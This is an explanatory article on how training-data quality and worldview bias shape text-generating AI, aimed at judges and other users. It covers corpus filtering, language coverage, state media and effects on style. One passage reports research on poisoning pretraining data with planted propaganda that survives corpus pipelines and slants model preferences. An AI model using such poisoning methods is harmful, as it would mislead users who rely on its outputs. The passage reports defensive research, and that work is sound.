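# Data quality and worldview bias in the training data of text-generating AI, and how judges and other users can assess them

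## What do "data quality" and "worldview bias" mean for a system that writes text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and lawyers, officials and some judges use them to summarise files, look up law and draft prose. A model learns grammar and facts from its training corpus, which is all the text it is trained on, instead of having developers write them in by hand. A corpus now runs to trillions of words, and its errors, omissions and biases can appear in the model's answers.

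Complaints about training data usually concern either data quality (roughly, whether the text is good enough for the job) or worldview bias (whether the system's answers lean towards some people's way of seeing things). The two overlap less than one might expect, but they are hard to tell apart without knowing how the system generates text.

### From corpus to answer

Give a model the words "So long and thanks for" and it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In the illustration that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one entry, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (The entries are strictly "tokens", which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

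A model learns almost everything it appears to know by practicing finishing text. To finish "The square root of 4 is" correctly, it needs some arithmetic, and to finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin's list also includes "The professor said that he", and a model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with men. The training procedure does not separate facts from prejudices, because both are regularities in text.

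Developers call the first and largest round of this practice pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data was published in full by its makers, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners. Pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, along with academic papers and other sources. The model then trained on another 100 billion tokens with a higher share of code, mathematics and question-and-answer text, followed by a set of long documents. Many developers call such an intermediate phase midtraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The model is still practicing next-word prediction in this phase, and the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice at being an assistant.

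The web is no longer the only large source. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sources include Wikipedia, patents, the FreeLaw collection of legal texts and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens, and the team did not check most of this synthetic text for correctness.

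Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers to imitate, then pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and often finish with exercises that a program can score. This takes much less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.2 million examples and 260,000 preference pairs for the direct-answer version of Olmo 3. A few people's judgments can have a large effect on the model at this stage. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

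Retrieval is the last stage at which data enters the system, and it happens when the user asks a question. Software searches a database or the web and gives the model the documents it finds, along with the user's words. This changes the material the model works from but not its learned settings. A legal tool can therefore supply a statute that Parliament amended last week, while the model's tendencies in phrasing and emphasis when summarising it still come from the earlier stages.

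### The parts of data quality

*Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) argued that firms trying to improve their data focused too narrowly on accuracy, while the people who used the data cared about much more. It defined high-quality data as data "fit for use by data consumers", a definition that *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) still quotes. Wang and Strong had business databases in mind, so their scheme needs some adapting for a corpus of prose.

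Accuracy and currency are both easy to apply to text. Text is accurate if its statements are true. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) defines currency as data being "of the right age", which is a better test than newness. A tenant asking about notice periods needs this year's law, but a judge asking what a word meant in 1791 needs text from around 1791, and recent writing would make that meaning harder to find.

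Completeness is harder to apply to a corpus of human writing. In a database, it means that every expected field has a value, but nobody has a list of what such a corpus ought to contain. The workable substitute is coverage, meaning which people, places, periods and subjects the text deals with, and in what proportions. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and how it entered the corpus. Outsiders mostly lack this record for commercial systems. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the makers of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose their exact training data. Missing provenance makes the other parts of data quality harder to judge too, because many statements about quality need reference data or knowledge of the context to back them up, as *The Data Hospital* (2026) observes of research data.

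All of these concern whether the data is fit for its use, as *K2-Horizon* illustrates. *K2-Horizon* defends its unchecked mathematics by treating every token as a small lesson about the words before it. A worked solution containing "2+2=5" has one bad lesson and perhaps thousands of good ones, so throwing out the document would lose more than it saved. This seems reasonable for teaching a model how algebra proceeds, but it is much less reassuring when the one bad token is a filing deadline. The argument also assumes that errors are scattered. If most documents that mention a rule make the same mistake about it, the model learns that mistake.

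European law builds the same idea into its standard for high-risk AI systems. Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act, as Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes it, requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, error-free and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page says simply "free of errors", which is stricter than the article and which no corpus of trillions of words could meet. (Developers also use "quality" for the score that a quality filter, a program deciding which texts to keep, gives to a web page. That is a much narrower notion.)

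### What worldview bias is, and what it is not

Worldview bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs towards the assumptions, values or categories of some groups, places or periods. The tilt has to be systematic because a single answer can lean one way by chance. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), a paper on dictionary-making, distinguishes two forms of it: cultural bias, where a model reproduces the norms that dominate its training data, and epistemic bias, where it amplifies the most common kind of knowledge in that data.

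Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use "worldview" in its widest sense, to mean beliefs about what reality is and how it works. They gave eight models two questionnaires from human psychology. The models agreed with one another on about half of the positions in one survey, and in the other they rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 adults did. The researchers also compared a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with its post-trained version. On three of the four scales, the base model scored within the human range and the post-trained model scored below it. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that not every tilt comes from the pretraining corpus.

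Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) prefer "stance" to "bias" in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, their study of political leanings, because people tend to hear "bias" as something that needs correcting. Their choice is reasonable, since modern writing leans heavily against slavery and a model that shares this leaning doesn't need correcting. Someone who shows that an output leans one way still has to argue separately that the leaning is a defect in a given use.

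Suppose a judge asks a model to summarise an eviction file. The summary might contain a factual error, such as a notice period of 14 days when the statute sets 30, or cite a decision that no court gave. Jurafsky and Martin call both "hallucination" and trace them to next-word training, which rewards predictable, coherent text but cannot enforce truth. If the summary calls tenants of a certain nationality unreliable, that is a stereotype, and an attentive reader will probably notice it. But a summary with no false statements, invented citations or slurs might still present the case entirely as a breach of contract and mention the tenant's lost job only in a subordinate clause. A clerk who checks every sentence against the file will not notice this slant without thinking of another way to tell the same facts.

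The categories overlap. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) reports that a chatbot for questions about a United Nations treaty on the high seas wrongly described the treaty's preamble as referring to "equity". Its developers suspected that the model was repeating a word that corporate websites use constantly. If so, a bias in the training data caused a factual error.

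Data can also be high in quality but unbalanced, or the reverse. *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (2023) compared how online platforms present the same topics in different languages, and concluded that even Wikipedia's articles reflect the dominant intellectual traditions of each language community. Even if every sentence in one edition were true and well sourced, a model trained only on that edition would learn one tradition's account. Conversely, a corpus split evenly between articles by landlords' lawyers and articles by tenants' lawyers would be balanced between the two sides, but it would still be inaccurate if every article stated a notice period that the legislature has since changed.

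### How 80 per cent becomes nearly all

An invented example shows how an imbalance in training text affects a model. Suppose the text contains 1,000 sentences about evictions that begin "The tenant". Of these, 800 continue with "defaulted" and 200 with "could not pay", and nothing else in the text helps to predict which wording comes next.

Pretraining adjusts the model so as to minimise cross-entropy, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the text. For each word the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word predicted with certainty costs nothing, and a word predicted at nearly zero costs a great deal. If the model gives "defaulted" the probability *p* and "could not pay" the rest, its average penalty over the 1,000 sentences is

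−0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/*p* = 0.2/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8. The penalty there is about 0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.93 at *p* = 0.99, where each of the 200 minority sentences adds a large penalty. This stage therefore does not exaggerate the majority, because a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the split in the data.

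The exaggeration can begin when the program picks a word. It may draw a word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, and developers usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature. The odds here are 4 to 1, so at a temperature of 0.5 they become 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, and the program picks the more likely word about 94% of the time (16/17). At 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, more than a million to one. The program can also skip the draw and always pick the most likely word.

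| How the program chooses | "defaulted", per 1,000 drafts | "could not pay", per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 941 | 59 |
| Always the likeliest word | 1,000 | 0 |

Real training data is messier than this. A prompt written in the style of a tenant's witness statement would change the probabilities, since the model bases its predictions on all the text it has been given. But a neutral request produces roughly the overall split in the training data, with the more common side appearing even more often.

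Post-training can also sharpen the tilt, whatever the temperature. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a simple case in which preference training multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by the probability that the raters' preferences imply, then rescales. If the raters also favour "defaulted" by 80 to 20, its probability becomes 0.64/0.68, which is 0.94 again. If they are evenly divided, it stays at the corpus's 0.8, so neutral raters do not cancel the tilt.

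Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many next words a model is effectively choosing among. By its formula, the 80/20 split counts as 1.65 choices and the 94/6 split as 1.25. In Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the post-trained versions had between a half and a fifth as many effective choices as the base versions, and at the start of an answer the number could fall from 12 to 1.2.

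Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a simpler test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30, and asked 200 separate times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Yet it gave the 70/30 split correctly when asked to describe it in one reply. In OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the gap between the requested and actual split widened at every step of post-training. These results support the eviction example but do not prove it, because following an instruction to randomise is a different task from choosing between two descriptions of a tenant, and base models were also imperfect at randomising.

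Some of this narrowing is an improvement, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives fewer different ones. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Olmo 3. They found that narrowing among correct answers made up 38 per cent of the lost variety on a set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Questions about contested values have no answer key, so researchers cannot separate the effects there. On one such set, the step-by-step reasoning version had lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning, but its vocabulary stayed about as varied or became more so, which means that two drafts can be worded quite differently and still take the same view.

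A judge who asks for a summary of the file sees a fluent paragraph beginning "The tenant defaulted", with none of these numbers and no sign that a fifth of the underlying sentences put it another way. The sentence may be true, but it also suggests fault, which is close to the point in dispute when relief depends on why the rent went unpaid. Asking again is a weak check. If the system writes "defaulted" 94 per cent of the time, three new drafts will all use the word about 83 times in 100, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the same 1,000 sentences.

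## Whose writing do training corpora over-represent?

Training corpora mostly over-represent the writing of people who publish in English on freely accessible websites, especially those who explain science and software. The degree depends on the comparison. English is heavily over-represented in every large open corpus relative to the world's population. Its share stands out less when the comparison is with the web, and computer code and mathematics are then the most over-represented, because developers deliberately give them extra weight.

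Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, so the evidence comes from open ones. The main examples are Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute built for Olmo 3; FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, and its multilingual successor FineWeb2; and the corpus behind Apertus, an open Swiss model. All four take most of their text from the same web crawl. To see what happens to a page on its way into a corpus, imagine a tenants' association in Mombasa publishes one about eviction notices, in Swahili and in English.

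### What the crawler reaches

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of web pages. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Its statistics group pages by the ending of the web address. In the 2026 crawls up to March, European endings such as .de and .fr accounted for 29.70 per cent of pages, Asian ones for 8.89 per cent, South American ones for 2.97 per cent and African ones for 0.61 per cent. That is about 49 pages with European endings for each one with an African ending. Another 45 per cent of pages used .com or .net, which are not tied to a place, so these figures do not count a Kenyan firm with a .com address as African.

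These shares partly reflect how the crawler works. Pages under .uk fell from 2.38 per cent of the total in 2021 to 0.77 per cent in 2023, then rose to 2.09 per cent in 2024. The amount of British writing online presumably did not change that much.

The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors which pages not to collect, and it avoids overloading servers. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked sites tend to be under-represented as a result. If an owner blocks the crawler later, most corpora keep the pages already collected. *Apertus* (2025) instead checked the robots.txt files of up to two million sites as they stood in January 2025, and removed everything those files blocked from data going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of its English text and 4 per cent of the rest.

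Adding pages from neglected places is slower. Vaughan, an engineer at the crawling organisation, reports that 67 volunteers added more than 4,700 web addresses in languages other than English to the crawler's starting list.

### Sorting by language

Software next guesses the language of each page and scores its confidence in the guess. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that about 40 per cent of crawled documents pass FineWeb's test for English, which requires a score of at least 0.65. Dolma 3 keeps only English, so the Swahili version of the Mombasa page is removed at this step. FineWeb2 starts from the other 60 per cent and sorts it into 1,868 combinations of language and script.

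People speak more than 7,000 languages, and language-identification software either discards text in a language it has no label for or files it under another language. For languages that do have a label, developers must choose the minimum confidence score for keeping a page. A single cut-off would treat languages very unequally, because the software tends to give lower scores to languages that closely resemble others. Penedo and colleagues therefore set each language's cut-off at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The best cut-offs for Arabic and Russian were above 0.8. The best for Swahili was around 0.3, which still removed almost 65 per cent of the pages labelled as Swahili. An older corpus used 0.7 for every language, which would have removed even more of the Swahili pages.

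Penedo and colleagues found that for many small languages, almost all the remaining text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on this text could learn decent grammar but take most of its examples of how people argue, judge and assign blame from scripture.

Languages with many speakers can be scarce too. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation, copies the language table for one 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with roughly 65 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127 per cent of pages, or about one in 7,900. Amharic, with roughly 35 million, accounts for 0.0046 per cent. The speaker numbers are approximate, but no plausible error in them would explain such large gaps between numbers of speakers and shares of pages.

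Filters can exclude a page even if it is in English. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from the "about" pages of websites and extracted the writers' interests, social roles and locations. They then ran ten quality and language filters over the sites. Language detection missed English from some regions of the world, so the English version of the Mombasa page could also fail at this stage.

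### What filters count as good writing

Google's C4 corpus, built from a 2019 crawl, used a crude early filter that dropped every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by content and found that only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Much of the rest concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42 per cent of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those it labelled White American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed. These differences arose because some of the listed words are common in pages by or about the affected groups.

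Later filters learned from examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to favour web pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. These articles suit the comparison because the writers are of similar age and work in the same genre, while their schools' postcodes provide information about the surrounding area. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary acclaim, so it is hard to defend the preference as a way of selecting better information. *AboutMe* also reports that some quality classifiers behave like topic filters, favouring some subjects over others.

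Developers have since replaced the filters those studies describe, and the newer filters use a different standard of good writing. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Dolma 3 classifier on four sets of good examples. One contains Reddit answers that explain things in simple terms. The other three consist mostly of instructions and chatbot conversations, including a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer to a question. This may favor the Mombasa association's guide to eviction notices, and it probably works against a tenant's angry account of being evicted, although that account may contain facts that no guide would include.

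Apertus avoids some of this problem, but its training data was filtered differently for large and small languages. For 20 large languages besides English, its developers had classifiers to pick "structured and knowledge-rich" pages. They kept the best-scoring third of these pages early in training and only the best tenth later. They had no such classifier for smaller languages, so they kept a random third and then a random tenth to preserve the balance between languages. Swahili therefore lost good and bad pages alike, while German lost the pages that a classifier ranked lowest. The filter for toxic text covers only nine languages and removes the 5 per cent of pages that score highest for toxicity in each, however many are harmful.

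### Removing copies and setting weights

Much of the text on the web is duplicated, and the same page often appears in many crawls. Dolma 3 began with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, symbols, spam, repetition and non-English text cut this to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and then removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. When several pages were nearly identical, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled one.

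Removing duplicates reduces the presence of publishers whose text appears in many places, such as news agencies and companies that issue press releases. FineWeb removes fewer of these copies because it deduplicates each crawl separately. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb2, and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. The share of state media would not necessarily halve, because there would also be fewer copies of other frequently crawled pages.

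After removing duplicates, the Dolma 3 team deliberately added back copies of some pages. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. In one of their examples, the lowest 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times in the training data. The classifier's score therefore affects how much influence a page has, as well as whether it is included.

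To choose the balance of topics, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them, and fitted equations that predicted test performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted error, while limiting how often any text could repeat. The resulting mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics, technology and software development than the web does. When the team used tests that emphasised coding or question-answering, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured those abilities instead. The choice of tests therefore helps determine whose writing the model is trained on most, but the procedure does not measure how fairly the mixture covers people or places.

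The effect on sources is visible in the token counts (percentages in the middle column follow from the published totals):

| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of the text available | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 0.2% | 0.86% |
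| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Mathematical pages gained about sevenfold and code nearly fivefold. Wikipedia's tiny share may surprise anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a talking encyclopaedia.

The mix of training data for Apertus shifts in a similar way. By its published token counts, web text in languages other than English falls from about 41 per cent of the data in the first stage to 33 per cent in the last, while English web text stays at around 55 per cent. Most of the difference goes to code and mathematics, which grow from 3 per cent to about 11.

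These weights don't directly measure political opinion, but Ceron and colleagues counted between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the training sets they sampled.

### Text that is out of date

Corpora also over-represent older writing, because it has had longer to accumulate. The web pages in Dolma 3 end in December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, though the model trained on it came out at the end of 2025. English FineWeb covers 2013 to 2025. If a legislature rewrote its eviction rules in 2024, such a corpus would contain a decade of pages explaining the old rules and perhaps a year of pages on the new ones.

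Old text also preserves old assumptions. If the reform distinguished between tenants who cannot pay and tenants who refuse to, most earlier pages would lack that distinction, and a model that retrieved the new rule might still describe the tenant in the old terms. Keeping the newest of several near-identical pages helps only when someone has updated the page, and nobody updates an abandoned law firm blog.

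### Machine-written text

The last type of training data is text that no person wrote, such as the synthetic tokens in *K2-Horizon*. In Olmo 3, it appears mainly in midtraining, where the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic together make up about 57.5 per cent of the tokens.

Much, but not all, of this is mathematics and programming. The team used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions from academically relevant forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 per cent of the tokens. Another 3 per cent consists of questions and answails about Wikipedia passages, generated by Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. The people who wrote the source text gain influence this way, but only after another model selects which of their points to turn into questions and marks which answers are correct. A disagreement between forum users may be reduced to one correct option and several wrong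 ones.

The crawl also collects machine-written text that isn't labelled as such. The published steps for building Dolma 3's web collection remove spam and repetitive pages, but don't test whether a person wrote the text. Because the quality classifier was trained largely on chatbot conversations, it may give higher scores to pages that a chatbot wrote. This is an inference from the training examples, and measuring the effect would require a reliable way to tell machine-written pages from human-written ones.

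In small languages, machine translation is the greater concern. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages at once. The poor quality of the translations suggested that machines had made them, and such text formed a large fraction of all web content in the smaller languages. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages, probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money. Collecting more pages in such a language can therefore add very little of its speakers' own thinking, even though a higher token count suggests better coverage.

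### State media and propaganda

Governments have reasons to publish a lot of free text, and many independent publishers now have reasons to keep theirs away from crawlers. Li and colleagues matched web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2 against a database that rates how much governments control each state or public media outlet. Their "state media" category includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, so text in it is not necessarily propaganda.

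State media supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 per cent in 2013, but controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39 to 93 per cent. An early jump in 2016 came from an increase in controlled material, while the latest, from late 2024, came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. Respecting those outlets' refusal is fair to them, but it left the corpus with a worse selection of news. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. The 2022 ratings show a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent.

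State media supply a far larger share of the text in some smaller languages. In FineWeb2, 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages come from state media. Government-controlled outlets account for 58.5 per cent of those state-media pages, or about one Uyghur page in ten. The state-media share alone does not show whether a government controls the outlets. It is 7.8 per cent for Belarusian and 7.7 per cent for Norwegian Nynorsk, but all of the Nynorsk share comes from an independent broadcaster.

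Counting text from outlets' own websites misses copies on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an official app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched for long overlaps with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open corpus. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword.

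Li and colleagues' finding that state media account for only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages is compatible with this result, though the corpora and definitions differ. Only 12 per cent of the matches, or about 0.2 per cent of the corpus, came from a known government or news site. The rest of the scripted text had spread to other sites, where a reader would have no obvious sign of its origin.

To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text. They compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80 per cent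 of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less strongly. Part of the effect therefore comes from additional training on Chinese text of any sort, and the scripted news adds to it.

Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, and the researchers do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, so the size of the shift may differ in today's chatbots. Their evidence on commercial systems is less direct. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time, against about half for other questions. In a further test of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a language, answers in the local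 language favoured the government more where the press was less free. This pattern could have other causes, including what people in those countries choose to write or feel unable to write. The argument depends on the agreement between the studies, and it is strongest for China, where the researchers could trace the text.

These governments may have been addressing their citizens without considering language models. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated how much text planted by outsiders could survive the preparation of a corpus. They estimated that it could reach the training set in 0.13 per cent of crawled documents. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate describes what is possible with one pipeline, not how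 much planted text is in corpora now.

They also trained small models on data with a known amount of slanted text about pairs of rival companies. When one token in a thousand came from slanted text, the largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), favoured the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent without the slanted text. After ordinary post-training, those rates were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. These results are mildly reassuring, but commercial models are far larger, and a preference between car makers may fade more easily than a view of a war repeated across thousands of pages.

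Some developers now deliberately filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter against Russian state propaganda that covers, among other things, websites under EU sanctions. Its developers argue that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view on certain subjects, so the Russian-language web shows only that view. This is a judgment about politics as well as data quality, and the facts they give support it. Blocking websites will not be enough if Russian propaganda spreads as the Chinese scripts did, because 88 per cent of the matches to those scripts were outside the known government and news sites.

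## How does training data shape the grammar and style of generated text?

A model learns its sentence patterns from the training corpus, and post-training makes it use some of them far more often than people do. The result is a formal, noun-heavy style that persists even when the user asks for a different one. Style matters more in a court file than in most documents, where it is a matter of taste. Grammar affects who seems responsible for an event, and models' assessments of people vary with the dialect those people write in.

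### How common patterns become defaults

The process that turns an 80 per cent majority into nearly every draft affects grammar as well as word choice. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, studied it by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. They call a recurring sequence a template. When they asked an early OLMo model to summarise film reviews, 103 of its 500 summaries contained the pattern found in "creates a unique and intense viewing".

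OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the templates. About 76 per cent of the templates in model-written text were among the most common patterns in a sample of the pretraining data, compared with 35 per cent for human-written text. People also repeat themselves, but they rely less on common patterns. OLMo had already learned the templates by the first saved version the researchers tested, after 4 billion tokens, and later training did not overwrite them. About 97 per cent of the film summaries contained at least one template at every temperature setting.

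Stock phrases show the same pattern. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in a large collection of model-written text and 870 times in the corresponding collection of human-written text.

### What post-training adds

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of model and human grammar. They started with 12,000 English texts, including podcasts, fiction, news and academic articles. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. For each passage they counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary, using a scheme by the linguist Douglas Biber. They removed texts that any of the models had refused to continue or had continued unusably, which left 8,290.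 They used a second collection of 9,615 texts as a check.

These are four of the largest differences for GPT-4o, with invented examples:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Citing the broken boiler, the tenant stopped paying" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the rent was late is common ground" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
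| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "termination", "payment" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Joined phrases | "rent and service charges" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average difference between the paired passages divided by how much those differences vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The six models included base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions resembled GPT-4o. Each base model shares a pretraining corpus with its post-trained version, so that corpus alone cannot explain the difference in style. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its passages, whatever the genre. Larger models were no closer to human style than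 smaller ones.

Shaib and colleagues trace templates to pretraining, which is compatible with this finding if pretraining supplies the patterns and post-training changes how often the model uses them. Participial clauses are ordinary English and appear often in any large corpus, but using them five times as often as people do is unusual.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly which part of post-training causes this, because the companies do not publish the details. Raters may prefer polished prose. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related preference in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers in place of human raters during post-training. These programs often gave texts in African American Language lower scores than matching texts in mainstream English. They also favoured mainstream replies when the user had written in African American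 Language. Training on such scores can push a model away from the dialect, however much of it the corpus contains.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, but later research has found similar effects. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model's help contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives than essays they wrote alone. Models told to make minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, while human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. A witness who asks a chatbot to tidy up a statement may therefore get back a text with far fewer phrases like "I saw" and "I thought". Asking for a particular person's style may not help much, since *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that six models each kept a recognisable style of their own while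 imitating human reviewers.

The difference is smaller in scientific writing, which is already formal. A statistical test in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) would pick out the model-modified text from a pair containing it and an original about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The paper also notes that models often removed references when asked to improve a text. Removing references from a legal document would be much more serious than a change in style, such as an added adjective.

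### When people's writing converges

Model style also spreads into text that people consider their own. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models were making writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning intact, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, describes a sharp drop in the variety of linguistic complexity online when ChatGPT launched, and further falls as its use grew. Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, but the researchers also had models polish or rephrase human texts, and this reduced the variety too.

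Convergence may affect some writers more than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, scored by software on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

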